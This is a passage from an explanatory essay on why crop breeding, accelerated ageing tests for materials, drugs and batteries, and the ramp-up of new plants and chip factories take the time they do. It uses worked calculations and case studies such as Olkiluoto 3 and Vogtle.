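Genetically modified crops take longer still. Bringing a new modified trait to market used to take 13.1 years and now takes 16.5, according to AgbioInvestor's *Time and Cost of New Agrochemical Product Discovery, Development and Registration*, which cites an industry study from 2022. The cost fell by $21 million over ten years. Plant growth did not slow in that decade, so the extra 3.4 years must have other causes, perhaps more complicated traits or slower approvals. The cause can't be determined from the two totals alone, and the industry has an interest in blaming regulators.

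Most of the time in tree breeding is spent waiting for trees to grow. *Genomic selection for growth characteristics in Korean red pine* assumes that the tree needs 15 years before it can reproduce. Breeders who judge parents by their offspring then wait another 30 years to see how the offspring grow, for a cycle of 45 years. Genomic selection removes the 30-year test, but breeders still have to wait 15 years for the tree to reproduce. If selection intensity and genetic variation are the same, the breeder's equation implies that genomic selection gives more gain per year when its accuracy is more than a third of the offspring test's. A breeder who starts at 25 could complete two of the 15-year cycles in a career, but not one 45-year cycle.

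An apple seedling usually takes several years to bear fruit, so breeders must wait that long to taste its apples. DNA tests let them discard seedlings with known faults early. Once they find a good tree, they can copy it by grafting, so they don't need to spend more generations producing a line that breeds true.

### AI-guided breeding in 2025 and 2026

There is little evidence so far that recent AI systems have produced better crops. *Sejong University team assesses potential, limits of generative AI in crop breeding* (The Korea Times, 2026) summarises a *Molecular Plant* review of 11 AI breeding systems. None had been independently evaluated or field-tested under real growing conditions. Five used large language models, and their own developers wrote the questions used to test them. The reviewers found no study in which a language model had improved the outcome of a breeding programme.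 They did find that language models help with searching the literature, and that other AI systems show promise in predicting what genes do. The main tools for predicting yield are still conventional statistics and deep learning.

In November 2026, the Chinese Academy of Agricultural Sciences and the company BioMap launched a model for vegetable breeding with 268 billion parameters. Its developers say that it makes selection at least a hundred times more efficient, because breeders can grow perhaps a hundred plants, instead of ten thousand, to find a good one. The Chinese news report by 李 (2026), *“智远蔬菜大模型”筑牢蔬菜种业振兴科技根基*, gives cold-tolerant cabbage as an example. The model finds candidate genes in minutes instead of weeks and suggests parent plants, and breeders then test the resulting plants in an early-spring crop and an overwintering one. If the claim is right, breeders will need far fewer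 plants and plots, but the cabbages will still take as long to grow.

In September 2026, the Belgian firm Rainbow Crops announced it would develop gene-edited maize with the seed company Vylor, using AI to choose gene combinations. Food Ingredients First's *AI and gene editing accelerate climate-resilient corn development for food ingredients* quotes Rainbow Crops' chief executive on the expected benefits but gives no field results.

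A joint project between the Yazhou Bay National Laboratory and Huawei aims to halve the time it takes to breed a crop variety, to three or four years (People's Daily Online's *AI cracks the code for faster, better crops*). One of the laboratory's scientists calls data "the core bottleneck", because records of genes, traits and environments are stored in separate places. Better software can help bring these records together, but new field records still come only once per harvest.

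Three or four years would be very quick for wheat, even if AI picked the perfect cross on the first day. Making the cross and producing doubled haploids might take a year and a half. The breeder would need another season to grow enough seed and drop the obvious failures. Official trials on the German pattern would add three years, for a total of five and a half. With the British minimum of two years of trials, the total would be four and a half. If regulators trusted the AI's prediction enough to waive the trials, the breeder would still need about four seasons at ordinary sowing rates to turn one plant's seed into 250 tonnes, which would bring the total back to five and a half years.

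## Ageing tests for materials, batteries and components

Solar panels often carry a warranty of 25 years or more. A manufacturer that tested a panel for 25 years before selling it would be launching a design at least 25 years old. Escobar and Meeker (2006), in *A Review of Accelerated Test Models*, mention a similar problem with a communications satellite, whose schedule might allow only eight months to test components that have to work for 10 or 15 years.

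Testing more units does not reveal slow failures any sooner. If a seal wears out in its twelfth year, it will still be intact in every panel after a one-year test. Manufacturers therefore rely on accelerated ageing tests. They expose the product to harsher conditions than normal use and calculate its normal lifetime from the results.

### Faster use and higher temperatures

The simplest way to speed up an ageing test is to use the product more often. Escobar and Meeker describe a washing-machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at eight loads a week. At 112 loads a week, the median would fall to about ten months. Engineers could learn something useful within weeks, because they don't have to wait for every bearing to fail.

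Loading a bearing more often than in normal use shortens the test only if each load causes as much wear as it would at the normal pace. A toaster tested without cooling between slices will fail for reasons that don't apply in a kitchen. Some copier parts last for more copies when the machine prints faster, so a fast test would overestimate their life. Metal fatigue tests can run at 50 load cycles a second, which gives a million cycles in about five and a half hours, but a hundred million still take about 23 days.

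Faster use is no help for a satellite component that runs day and night. Here engineers have to speed up the ageing itself, usually with heat. Many products age through chemical reactions, and the Arrhenius equation describes how the rate of a simple reaction depends on temperature:

rate = *A* exp(−*E*/*kT*)

*T* is the temperature in kelvin, which is the Celsius temperature plus 273.15. *E* is the activation energy in electronvolts (eV), the minimum energy needed for the reaction to happen. *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ eV per kelvin, and *A* is a constant for the material.

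Suppose a component fails once a certain amount of the reaction has taken place. If the reaction goes ten times as fast, the component lasts a tenth as long. Dividing the rate at the test temperature by the rate at the temperature of use cancels *A* and gives the acceleration factor:

factor = exp[(*E*/*k*)(1/*T*use − 1/*T*test)]

For a component that runs at 55 °C and a test at 125 °C, the two temperatures are 328.15 and 398.15 kelvin.

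| Activation energy | Acceleration factor | What 1,000 test hours stand for | Test needed for a 30-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 eV | 22 | 2.6 years | 16 months |
| 0.6 eV | 42 | 4.8 years | 9 months |
| 0.7 eV | 78 | 8.9 years | 4.6 months |

The predicted lifetime depends strongly on the activation energy because it is in the exponent. An engineer who assumes 0.7 eV and tests for 4.6 months will conclude that the component lasts 30 years. If the true value is 0.5 eV, the test has shown only that it lasts 8.7 years.

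Engineers can measure the activation energy by testing components to failure at several temperatures. The logarithm of the lifetime, plotted against 1/*T*, should form a straight line with a slope of *E*/*k*. *The High Voltage Splitter board for the JUNO SPMT system* (2025) describes this method for the electronics of a neutrino detector in China.

Measuring the activation energy takes time because at least one of the test temperatures has to be lower. If the component above fails after 1,000 hours at 125 °C, it will last about 2,900 hours at 105 °C with an *E* of 0.7 eV, or 2,200 hours with an *E* of 0.5 eV. The gap is much clearer at 85 °C, where the lifetimes are 9,800 and 5,100 hours, but the engineers may have to wait more than a year to see it. Tests closer to normal conditions require less extrapolation but take longer.

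They often rely on past experience instead. For an adhesive-bonded power element designed to run at 50 °C, Escobar and Meeker report an activation energy of 0.4 to 0.6 eV, based on experience. The acceleration factor at 120 °C is then between 12.9 and 46.4, so a 1,000-hour test could represent 1.5 to 5.3 years at 50 °C.

In another of their examples, engineers wanted to know whether an electronic device would survive 30,000 hours at its normal operating temperature of 10 °C. None of the 30 units they tested at that temperature failed, while 14 out of 15 failed at 80 °C. Almost everything they learned about how the device fails therefore came from tests at temperatures well above normal use.

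### When the assumed mechanism is wrong

The calculation assumes that one reaction, or one slowest step, controls the ageing at every temperature from the test down to normal use. Escobar and Meeker call this a strong assumption that cannot be fully verified in most practical applications.

Suppose a component's insulation breaks down after 1,000 hours at 125 °C, with an activation energy of 0.7 eV, and its solder joints corrode through after 5,000 hours at the same temperature, with an activation energy of 0.3 eV. In a test at 125 °C, every unit fails because of its insulation, so the engineers predict a life of 8.9 years in normal use at 55 °C. But corrosion is only 6.5 times as fast at 125 °C as at 55 °C, so in normal use the joints fail after 3.7 years. Testing more units or measuring the insulation more precisely would not have revealed the mistake.

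Harsh tests can also cause failures that would never happen in normal use. Escobar and Meeker cite a company that spent a lot of money eliminating one such failure.

Standard tests did not predict the early failure of some solar panels. Many panels installed between 2010 and 2012 had a backsheet, the layer that insulates the electrical parts at the back, made of polyamide, which was cheaper and easier to recycle than the usual plastics. Owen-Bellini, Moffitt and colleagues (2021), in *Towards validation of combined-accelerated stress testing through failure analysis*, report that one such product, AAA, cracked after as little as four years outdoors and that more than 90 per cent of the sheets failed within seven. Cracked backsheets can cause electric shocks and arcing. Panels with AAA totalled more than 12 gigawatts of capacity, and the company that made the sheets had gone bankrupt. Machine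 Design's *Why Do Some Solar Panels Fail Prematurely* quotes Xiaohong Gu, a materials engineer at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, as saying that such backsheets cracked "despite meeting standard requirements".

The standard tests for solar panels, IEC 61215, include 1,000 hours at 85 °C and 85 per cent humidity, repeated heating and cooling, and a modest dose of ultraviolet light. *Correlation of Advanced Accelerated Stress Testing with Polyamide-Based Photovoltaic Backsheet Field-Failures* explains that conventional tests missed the cracking of polyamide backsheets because they did not apply the necessary combination or sequence of stresses. Sunlight first made the plastic brittle, and then it cracked under stress as the panel expanded and contracted. If a panel gets plenty of heat but little light, the plastic stays tough enough to survive that stress.

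Owen-Bellini and colleagues tested small solar panels in a chamber that combines light, heat, cold, humidity, water spray and mechanical pressure. After 184 days, the backsheet of one panel had cracked along the metal ribbons that connect the cells. The backsheet's outer surface showed the same chemical changes as backsheets from panels aged outdoors. A panel from Rome had cracked between the cells instead, but a computer model indicated that the chamber also put stress on that area.

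The designers of this test avoid conditions that could not occur in nature, which prevents unrealistic failures but limits how much time they can save. In 184 days, the test reproduced damage that took at least four years outdoors, a speedup of about eight times. At the same rate, a test covering a 25-year life would take about three years. *Accelerated Testing Reproducing Backsheet Field Observations* (2019), from the commercial test laboratory PVEL, describes another sequence of stresses for backsheets that took about nine months. In both cases, the engineers already knew from failed panels what kind of damage the test should produce.

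### Creep and the 100,000-hour test

Steam pipes and turbine blades carry heavy loads at high temperatures, and the metal slowly stretches until it breaks. Engineers call this creep. They commonly design power plants using the stress that a metal can bear for 100,000 hours, or 11.4 years, although many plants run much longer.

In 1952, Larson and Miller, two engineers at General Electric, proposed a way to estimate this stress from shorter tests. For a given stress, they treated the following quantity as constant:

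*P* = *T*(*C* + log₁₀ *t*)

Here *T* is the temperature in kelvin, *t* is the time to rupture in hours, and *C* is a constant, about 20 for many steels. The formula is closely related to the Arrhenius equation. If the time to rupture is *B* exp(*E*/*kT*), its logarithm is log₁₀ *B* + *E*/(2.3*kT*). Setting *C* = −log₁₀ *B* and rearranging gives *T*(*C* + log₁₀ *t*) = *E*/(2.3*k*), which is *P*. The activation energy *E* falls as the stress rises, so each stress has its own value of *P*.

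A steel that lasts 100,000 hours at 600 °C has a *P* of about 21,800. According to the formula, it should break after about six months at 650 °C, or 11 days at 700 °C. The table shows what engineers would conclude from each test using each of two values of *C*.

| Test temperature | Time to rupture | Predicted life at 600 °C if *C* is 20 | Predicted life at 600 °C if *C* is 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
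| 700 °C | 270 hours | 11.4 years | 3.1 years |
| 650 °C | 4,430 hours | 11.4 years | 5.9 years |

The six-month test gives a less uncertain prediction than the 11-day test, but the prediction still varies by a factor of nearly two. A common rule is to extrapolate to no more than three times the length of the longest tests. By this rule, a 100,000-hour figure requires tests of about 33,000 hours, or nearly four years.

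Engineers have good reason to be this careful. Several steels containing 9 to 12 per cent chromium looked very strong in early creep tests, and power companies began to build with them. Longer tests showed that their strength fell faster than the extrapolation had predicted, and the authorities had to lower the design limits. In some of these steels, the fine particles that strengthen the metal dissolve over tens of thousands of hours while coarser ones form. A short test ends before this has progressed far, and a hotter test may not reproduce it correctly. Japan's National Institute for Materials Science ran one creep test for more than 40 years, until 2011.

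### Qualifying an alloy or a nuclear fuel

Before a company can use a new alloy in a high-temperature reactor, it needs test data on several batches of the metal, on welds, and on both constant and varying loads. Most of these tests can run in parallel, so the longest creep tests usually set the minimum time.

The US Department of Energy spent 12 years and about $15 million getting the nickel alloy 617 into the design code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, which accepted it around 2020 for use at up to 950 °C. It was the first new metal added to the code for high-temperature reactors in about 30 years. Better organisation or AI could shorten the analysis and committee work, but the creep tests alone needed several years.

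A new nuclear fuel takes longer, often 20 years or more. Researchers first make samples and irradiate them in a test reactor. The samples then have to cool, often for months, before technicians can examine them behind thick shielding. Researchers put other samples through simulated accidents. Finally, a power company may load a few trial assemblies into a commercial reactor, where fuel typically stays for three operating periods of 18 months, or four and a half years.

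Each step depends on results from the one before, and if researchers find a fault, they may have to go back to making new samples. The US programme for TRISO fuel, which consists of tiny uranium particles in protective coatings, began in 2002. Its first major irradiation lasted from late 2006 to late 2009, and the last ended in 2020.

Researchers can speed up irradiation by exposing nuclear fuel to more neutrons. If atoms split three times as fast, the same number split in a third of the time. But the fuel also produces heat three times as fast, so the centre of an ordinary pellet gets much hotter than it would in a power reactor, which affects swelling, cracking and gas release. Using much smaller samples partly solves this because they lose heat more easily. Researchers then need results from fuel aged at the normal rate to show that a tiny sample behaves like a full-sized pellet.

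### Drug shelf life

Drugs decompose slowly in storage, so companies must show how long they stay good. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators agree on common standards, has long set the rules in its Q1A guideline. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) describes a new draft, Q1, which merges Q1A with five related guidelines. GMP-Verlag's *ICH*, a news page for drug manufacturers, reports that the ICH adopted the final version in November 2026.

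*Q1 Stability Testing of Drug Substances and Drug Products*, a draft published by the US regulator, the FDA, in 2025, calls for 12 months of data under normal storage conditions and six months under accelerated conditions, from three batches of a typical new synthetic drug. For drugs kept at room temperature, the normal test is usually at 25 °C and the accelerated one at 40 °C. With an activation energy of 0.7 eV, the Arrhenius factor between these temperatures is 3.7, so six months at 40 °C would be equivalent to about 22 months at 25 °C.

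Regulators limit how far a company can rely on that calculation. If the drug barely changes in either test, the company can claim a shelf life of up to twice the period covered by the normal-temperature data, but no more than 12 months beyond it. Twelve months of data therefore support a claim of at most 24 months. The accelerated test mainly determines whether the company may extrapolate at all. If the drug changes significantly at both the accelerated condition and an intermediate one, the company generally has to base the shelf life on the normal-temperature data alone. Other statistical models may justify a longer extrapolation, but the company has to confirm any extrapolated shelf life with normal-temperature data as they come in.

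The rules are stricter for biological drugs such as proteins and vaccines. These molecules depend on their folded shape, which is held together by many weak forces, so they may not decay at a steady rate. The draft generally requires data for the whole proposed shelf life.

These tests rarely delay a drug today, because companies can run them during a phase 3 trial that takes longer, but they could if trials became much shorter. The fastest plausible programme for an acute infection would end after 11.5 months, before the company had 12 months of storage data. Regulators could then start with a short shelf life and extend it later, as they did in 2021 when they raised the frozen shelf life of Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine from six months to nine. Patients would get the drug without delay, but pharmacies would have to replace their stock more often.

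### Predicting battery life from early cycles

Batteries lose capacity as they charge and discharge. Researchers usually measure a battery's life as the number of cycles before its capacity falls to 80 per cent of the original. *Pretrained battery transformer (PBT)* (2025) notes that testing batteries to the end of their lives can take months or years, which makes it a major bottleneck in battery development.

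In 2019, Kristen Severson and colleagues showed that they could predict a battery cell's lifetime from its first 100 cycles, without running it until it failed. They tested 124 lithium iron phosphate cells of the same commercial model and varied how they charged them. The cells lasted between about 150 and 2,300 cycles. For each cell, the researchers compared how the voltage fell during discharge in the 10th and 100th cycles. Most cells had lost hardly any capacity by the 100th cycle, but the voltage curves of those that would fail early had already changed shape. A statistical model based on these changes predicted the lifetimes of cells that had not been used to build it, with an average error of 9.1 per cent.

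Peter Attia and colleagues used early prediction in 2020 to find a way of charging batteries in ten minutes without wearing them out quickly. They considered 224 charging schedules. In each round, they ran cells for about four days, predicted how long the cells would last, and let an algorithm choose which schedules to try next. After four rounds, or 16 days, they found several good schedules. They estimated that testing all the schedules to the end of the cells' lives would have taken more than 500 days. They then tested nine schedules in full to check the predictions.

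Running shorter tests and testing fewer schedules cut the time from 500 days to 16. The rounds still had to run in sequence, because the algorithm needed each round's results to choose the next schedules. A faster algorithm would have saved almost no time, because charging and discharging took nearly all of the 16 days.

Newer work needs fewer cycles. *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation* (2025) predicts battery life from 28 physical measures, of which 14 describe the cell in its first cycle and 14 describe how it changes over the first 50. The average error was 9.1 per cent for 123 individual cells, the same as Severson's, and 6.4 per cent for the average lives of 37 groups of cells. The model made these predictions for large flat cells after training on published data from small cylindrical ones.

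For a battery that lasts 1,000 cycles, a 9.1 per cent error is 91 cycles. That is accurate enough to reject a design that lasts only 500 cycles, but not to choose between two cells that last 1,000 and 1,050. Averaging over many cells helps if the errors don't all go the same way. A company that offers a warranty also has to know how many batteries will fail unusually early, which can't be worked out from the average error.

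*Continuous ageing trajectory representations for knee-aware lifetime prediction of lithium-ion batteries* (2026) found that waiting longer makes predictions more accurate, with the error falling steadily as the model was given data from more early cycles. The "knee" is the point at which a battery's capacity, after a long slow decline, starts to drop quickly. A straight line through the early data would miss it. The paper also found that, under supposedly identical test conditions, cells in some batches had very similar lifetimes while those in others varied widely, perhaps because of differences in manufacturing. A model trained on one batch may therefore be less accurate on another, even if the chemistry is the same.

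*Battery Lifetime Prediction using Data-driven Modeling Approaches* (2026) raises another problem with Severson's method, which predicts life in cycles but not in years. Batteries also age while idle. A home battery cycled once a day completes about 5,500 cycles in 15 years. A laboratory that takes two hours per cycle can run that many in 15 months, but the battery will have had only 15 months of ageing from time alone. To account for the remaining years of ageing, researchers have to heat the cells and rely on the Arrhenius equation again.

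### Do the predictors work for new chemistries?

A model trained on one kind of battery may not work for another. *Pretrained battery transformer (PBT)* notes that many prediction methods depend on hand-picked measurements that may be unavailable or unsuitable for other chemistries and conditions. *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation* found that the importance of its physical measures varied with how the researchers cycled the cells.

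*Pretrained battery transformer (PBT)* tries to solve this by training a neural network on many sets of battery data, so that it can adapt to a new kind of battery with relatively few examples. This should work best when the new battery ages much like the old ones. Most public data are on lithium-ion batteries, so there is much less to learn from when a sodium or solid-state battery fails in a new way.

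Some evidence suggests that early data are informative in very different chemistries too. Iron-chromium flow batteries store energy in tanks of liquid that pumps move through a stack of cells. *Early Cycle Charge Trajectory Generative Prediction and Full Life Cycle Health Management* (2026) describes a model called FlowBD-E1, which predicted the voltage and current of later charging cycles from the first few with an average error of less than 1 per cent. This error is for the charging curves rather than the date of failure, so it isn't comparable with the 9.1 per cent for lithium-ion cells. The result shows that the general method works for flow batteries, but not that a model trained on lithium-ion cells would work for them.

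To find out whether a predictor works for a new chemistry, researchers have to run at least some of the new cells until they fail. If the cells last 3,000 cycles at six hours per cycle, a pace gentle enough to resemble normal use, the first test will take just over two years. With these results, researchers can screen later variants of the same chemistry in a few weeks, as long as the variants keep failing in the same way.

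## Commissioning, ramp-up and yield learning in new plants

A finished plant rarely produces its planned output on the first day. It first goes through commissioning, the checks and trial operation between the end of construction and normal production, and then through ramp-up, when output climbs to the planned level. Economists count both as part of the lag between an investment and the productive capital it pays for. Some of this time goes to physical steps that nobody can hurry, but a lot of it goes to finding and repairing design faults that nobody had noticed.

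### From dry runs to full load

Operators of a new chemical plant usually begin by running the equipment with air, water or some other safe substance, and repair whatever leaks or breaks. They then bring the plant to its working temperature and pressure before feeding in the real materials. *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981), a RAND Corporation study for the US Department of Energy, describes this sequence. The firms studied had planned an average of three and a half months for start-up. Most finished within four months, but a few slow ones raised the average to seven, and the slowest took 34. Construction had taken two years on average.

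The stages have to come in this order because each makes the next one safe. Filling the pipes with water first, for example, reveals leaks that would be dangerous if the pipes held hot acid. Before the owner takes over, the builder often also has to pass acceptance tests, in which the plant runs at an agreed output for an agreed period.

Nuclear plants go through similar stages with many more tests, and the operator needs a regulator's permission to move to the next stage. Construction of Olkiluoto 3, a 1,600-megawatt reactor in Finland, began in 2005 and was planned to finish in 2009. The reactor reached first criticality, the point at which the chain reaction sustains itself, in December 2021.

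| Date | What happened | What took time next |
|---|---|---|
| 16 December 2021 | The regulator permitted the first chain reaction and low-power tests | Final preparations |
| 21 December 2021 | First criticality | Physical: tests at low power |
| January 2022 | The reactor shut down automatically, which nobody had planned | Repair: finding and removing the cause |
| February 2022 | Tests showed that the turbine's control system needed changes | Repair: making the changes and testing again |
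| 12 March 2022 | The plant began supplying the grid, at 103 megawatts | Physical and regulatory: raising power in steps |
| May 2022 | Loose material turned up in the turbine's steam reheater | Repair: inspection and replacement |
| September 2022 | The plant reached full power | Physical: more tests |
| October 2022 | Cracks turned up in the pumps that feed water to the steam generators | Repair: investigation and new parts |
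| 16 April 2023 | Regular production began | |

The operator, TVO, needed separate permits to go above 5, 30 and 60 per cent of full power, according to NordenBladet. It also ran about 3,300 tests after connecting the plant to the grid (World Nuclear News, *Finnish EPR enters regular electricity production*, 2023). On the day of first criticality, TVO still expected regular production to start about six months later, in June 2022 (S&P Global, 2021), but it took nearly sixteen months.

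The six-month plan already allowed for the tests, the power steps and the permits, so most of the other ten months must have been spent finding and repairing faults. More spare parts and technicians can shorten repairs, so repairs are not in themselves serial time. Finding the faults is harder to speed up. A better designer might have foreseen that material would come off the steam guide plates, but once the plates were installed, TVO could discover the problem only by sending steam past them.

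### RAND's study of pioneer plants

Merrow and colleagues also studied how well new plants work after start-up. They collected confidential data on 44 plants from 34 oil, chemical and mineral firms in North America. Most of the plants used some technology never before used commercially. For 43 of the 44, the researchers could compare actual production with design capacity.

In their first three months, 43 new plants averaged about 40 per cent of their design capacity. Planners usually assume 85 to 95 per cent, with the rest lost to maintenance. In months 7 to 12 the plants averaged 72 per cent, and 22 of them fell short of 85 per cent. Nearly a quarter produced no more than half of their design capacity, and the owners of many of these permanently lowered their expectations.

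Four facts about a plant predicted most of the differences:

output = 85.8 − 9.7*n* + 0.33*b* − 4.1*w* − 17.9*s*

Output is the percentage of design capacity produced in months 7 to 12, and *n* is the number of process steps that are new to commercial use. The heat and mass balances are equations for the energy and material flowing through each step, and *b* is the percentage of these equations that engineers could base on data from earlier plants instead of theory. The variable *w* is the difficulty of handling waste, on a scale from 0 to 5, and *s* is 1 for a plant that mainly processes solids and 0 for any other.

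The equation predicts that a liquid-processing plant with two new steps, half of its balances known and a waste score of 2 will run at about 75 per cent of capacity. It predicts 57 per cent for a plant that processes solids but is otherwise the same.

Engineers use the balances to size every pipe and vessel. If only the last of ten steps is new, they know almost all the flows from experience, but if the first step is new, they have to guess what will reach the other nine. Plants that processed solids did worst, averaging 49 per cent of capacity compared with 84 per cent for the rest, and engineers had real data for only about a quarter of the balances in those plants. Merrow and colleagues suspected that the theory of how solids behave was much more primitive than the theory for liquids and gases.

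The equation accounts for about 90 per cent of the variation in output, but that figure probably overstates how good it is. The researchers chose the four variables from more than twenty candidates for their fit to these 43 plants, and the engineers who scored the waste problems probably knew how each plant had turned out. A simpler comparison is more convincing. The nine plants with no new steps averaged 94 per cent of capacity, compared with 66 per cent for the 34 plants with at least one.

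Waiting did little for plants that still worked poorly after a year, and they generally needed substantial new investment. Part of the loss was avoidable, because firms could have known all four facts while the process was still on paper, long before they spent most of the money. For example, they could have used fewer new steps at once or tried them first in a small pilot plant, which also takes time, but less than rebuilding a large one.

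### Yield in chip factories

A chip factory can pass all its equipment checks and still throw away most of its output. Its machines take hundreds of operations to build chips in layers on silicon discs called wafers, and a speck of dust can ruin a chip. In *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies in the Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996) distinguish line yield, the share of wafers that survive the process, from die yield, the share of chips on those wafers that work.

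Die yield depends on the defect density, *D*, which is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. A chip of area *A* has *AD* defects on average. If defects land at random and independently of each other, the probability that a chip has none is

yield = exp(−*AD*)

With one defect per square centimetre, 37 per cent of 1 cm² chips work. With 0.1 defects, 90 per cent do.

Suppose wafers need 12 weeks to pass through the factory, and engineers use what they learn from each pass to halve the defect density in the next. Reducing the density from 1.0 to 0.1 takes 3.3 halvings, or about 40 weeks. The table shows progress for a 1 cm² chip and for an 8 cm² chip, which is close to the largest that standard machines can print in one exposure.

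| Weeks | Defects per cm² | Yield of a 1 cm² chip | Yield of an 8 cm² chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 37% | 0.03% |
| 12 | 0.5 | 61% | 2% |
| 24 | 0.25 | 78% | 14% |
| 36 | 0.125 | 88% | 37% |
| 48 | 0.0625 | 94% | 61% |

The large chip needs 36 weeks of learning to reach the yield that the small one had at the start. In practice it does somewhat better, because real defects tend to cluster, leaving more chips untouched, and manufacturers can switch off a damaged part of a large chip and sell the rest.

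The steady halving is also a simplification. *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2004) cites a model in which each halving of waste takes roughly the same effort, but the last few defects may be harder to trace than the first.

Only part of the 12 weeks is serial time. Wafers spend much of that time queuing between machines, and a factory can move an urgent batch to the front of every queue. Appleyard and colleagues studied a company they call Supreme Technologies. Its development factory had only one each of several critical machines, so experiments had to wait their turn. The company also sent test chips abroad to be packaged by staff who gave such small batches low priority. More machines and a packaging line nearby would have removed both delays. Even without queues, a wafer would still have to go through every coating, baking and etching step in order.

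### Getting more from each cycle

With in-line inspection, engineers examine wafers between steps and can catch some problems before the chips are finished. If a machine sheds particles in the second week, they can find out that week instead of in the twelfth. Inspection works best for visible defects and can miss a layer that looks perfect but has the wrong electrical properties.

Engineers can test part of the process with a short run, in which a wafer goes through only the steps needed for one part of the chip, such as a single layer of wiring. If a short run takes two weeks, they can fit six rounds into the time of one full pass. But Appleyard and colleagues found that even familiar groups of steps often gave unexpected results when a factory combined them with new ones, so engineers still need a full pass to confirm that the whole process works.

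Engineers can also learn more from each full pass by splitting a lot, the batch of wafers that travels together. Half the wafers get the usual recipe at one step and half get a modified one, while everything else stays the same. Splitting lots at many steps lets a factory run many experiments in the same 12 weeks.

How much the factory learns this way depends on how much yields vary for other reasons. In *The Impact of Process Noise on VLSI Process Improvement*, Bohn (1995) estimated this variation, or noise, from detailed yield data for five factories and argued that the less noisy ones could learn faster. Suppose the yields of individual wafers have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Engineers would need about 233 wafers with each recipe to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a 3-point improvement. If the standard deviation were 5 points, they would need about 58, so they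 could test four times as many ideas with the same number of wafers.

Better engineers or software can also reduce the number of cycles. If engineers understood the defects well enough to cut their density to a quarter each cycle instead of a half, going from 1.0 to 0.1 would take about 20 weeks instead of 40. If they corrected everything at the first attempt, it would still take 12 weeks, because they would have to make a batch of chips to confirm that the corrections worked.

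### Learning takes deliberate work

Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that yields improved because engineers deliberately worked on them, whereas older studies of manufacturing had often treated falling costs as an automatic by-product of experience. Starting a new process also slowed the improvement of older ones in the same factory, because it drew engineers away to deal with its faults. A shortage of skilled people slows this part of ramp-up, so a company could speed it up by hiring more of them or perhaps by using AI.

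Experiments also use wafers and machine time that could have made chips for sale. Terwiesch and Bohn (2001) model this trade-off in *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up*. Suppose the factory in the example above uses a fifth of its wafers for experiments during the first 12 weeks. It loses about 7 working chips for every 100 chips it has the capacity to make. If the experiments raise the yield from 37 to 61 per cent, it gains 24 per 100 in every later period. Early experiments are therefore well worth their cost, even though new chips fetch their highest prices then.

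Those high prices also lead companies to begin production before they understand the process. Appleyard and colleagues compared eight processes for making the same kind of memory chip. A chip cost about $15 to make before counting yield losses, and poor yields added almost $14 more per chip to one early producer's costs than to the best producer's. Even so, companies generally lost more by entering the market late, because the price had fallen by then. A company may therefore choose a long ramp-up over a long wait in the laboratory, in which case the length of its ramp-up partly reflects a business decision.

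Reuters reported in August 2025, citing people who had seen Intel's test data, that about 5 per cent of the Panther Lake laptop chips made on Intel's 18A process met the company's specifications in late 2024, and about 10 per cent by the following summer. Intel said its yields were better than that. The figures can't be used directly in the formula for defects, because chips that work but run too slowly also fail the specifications. If the figures are roughly right, doubling the yield took more than half a year.

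### AI and digital copies of plants

Chipmakers already use AI to look for the causes of defects. Baudin notes in *Quality and Me (Part I)* that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, advertises machine learning as a basis of its yield work. The advertising doesn't show how many weeks this saves. If engineers take two weeks to interpret the results of a 12-week pass, software that interpreted them instantly would shorten the cycle from 14 weeks to 12. It would save much more time if it also found better corrections, because the factory would then need fewer cycles.

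Engineers can also start commissioning before the plant exists. They connect the control software to a digital copy of the plant, often called a digital twin, and test how the software responds to a stuck valve or a sudden shutdown. These tests might have caught some of the faults in Olkiluoto 3's turbine controls earlier. They would have caught the loose material in the reheater only if someone had thought to include weak guide plates in the model.

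Companies have announced encouraging but narrow results. BMW said in 2025 that its virtual factory had cut the time needed to check whether a new car would collide with anything along an assembly line from almost four weeks to three days. In January 2026, Siemens said that PepsiCo could use digital copies of its plants to find up to 90 per cent of potential problems before changing any equipment. To estimate the effect on ramp-up, one would need to compare how long similar plants take to reach full output with and without a digital copy, and neither company did so.

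### What the second plant avoids

A company that already has a working plant can avoid many of these problems by building another just like it. Intel began doing this with its chip factories around 1991 and called it "copy exactly". According to Terwiesch and Xu, Intel had previously let a new factory buy the latest equipment, and yields dropped when production moved there from the development factory. With the same equipment as the development factory and a frozen recipe, a new factory could continue from the yields already reached. However, Intel had to buy machines that were no longer the best available.

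Multiplex Electronics, another company that Appleyard and colleagues studied under a false name, also duplicated its equipment. It brought staff from the receiving factory to the development site for six months to a year. Before moving a process, it aimed for a defect density of 0.2 per square centimetre, equivalent to a yield of 82 per cent for a 1 cm² chip, and it expected the receiving factory to come within 1 per cent of the development site's yield. Each new process kept at least 70 per cent of the previous one's steps. At Supreme Technologies, by contrast, about 90 per cent of the steps in one new process were new, and the project finished roughly a year late. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, but the comparison is consistent with RAND's finding about new steps in chemical plants.

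TSMC's first factory in Arizona, a more recent case, uses a process the company was already running in Taiwan. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that the factory's early yields were about four percentage points higher than those of comparable Taiwanese factories. TSMC had earlier postponed production from 2024 to 2025, blaming a shortage of workers with the skills to install the equipment. A proven process could save TSMC most of the yield learning, but the company still had to find those workers.

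The American nuclear plant Vogtle has two reactors of the same new design, which the same company commissioned about a year apart.

| | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel loading announced | 14 October 2022 | 17 August 2023 |
| First criticality | 6 March 2023 | 14 February 2024 |
| Connection to the grid | 1 April 2023 | 1 March 2024 |
| Commercial operation | 31 July 2023 | 29 April 2024 |
| Days from fuel loading to criticality | 143 | 181 |
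| Days from criticality to commercial operation | 147 | 75 |

Unit 4 took half as long as Unit 3 to get from first criticality to commercial operation. It had also completed its hot tests, in which operators bring the plant to working temperature and pressure before loading fuel, in much less time, which Georgia Power (2023) credited to lessons from Unit 3. The regulator's work to license Unit 3 also helped it approve Unit 4, according to the NRC (2023).

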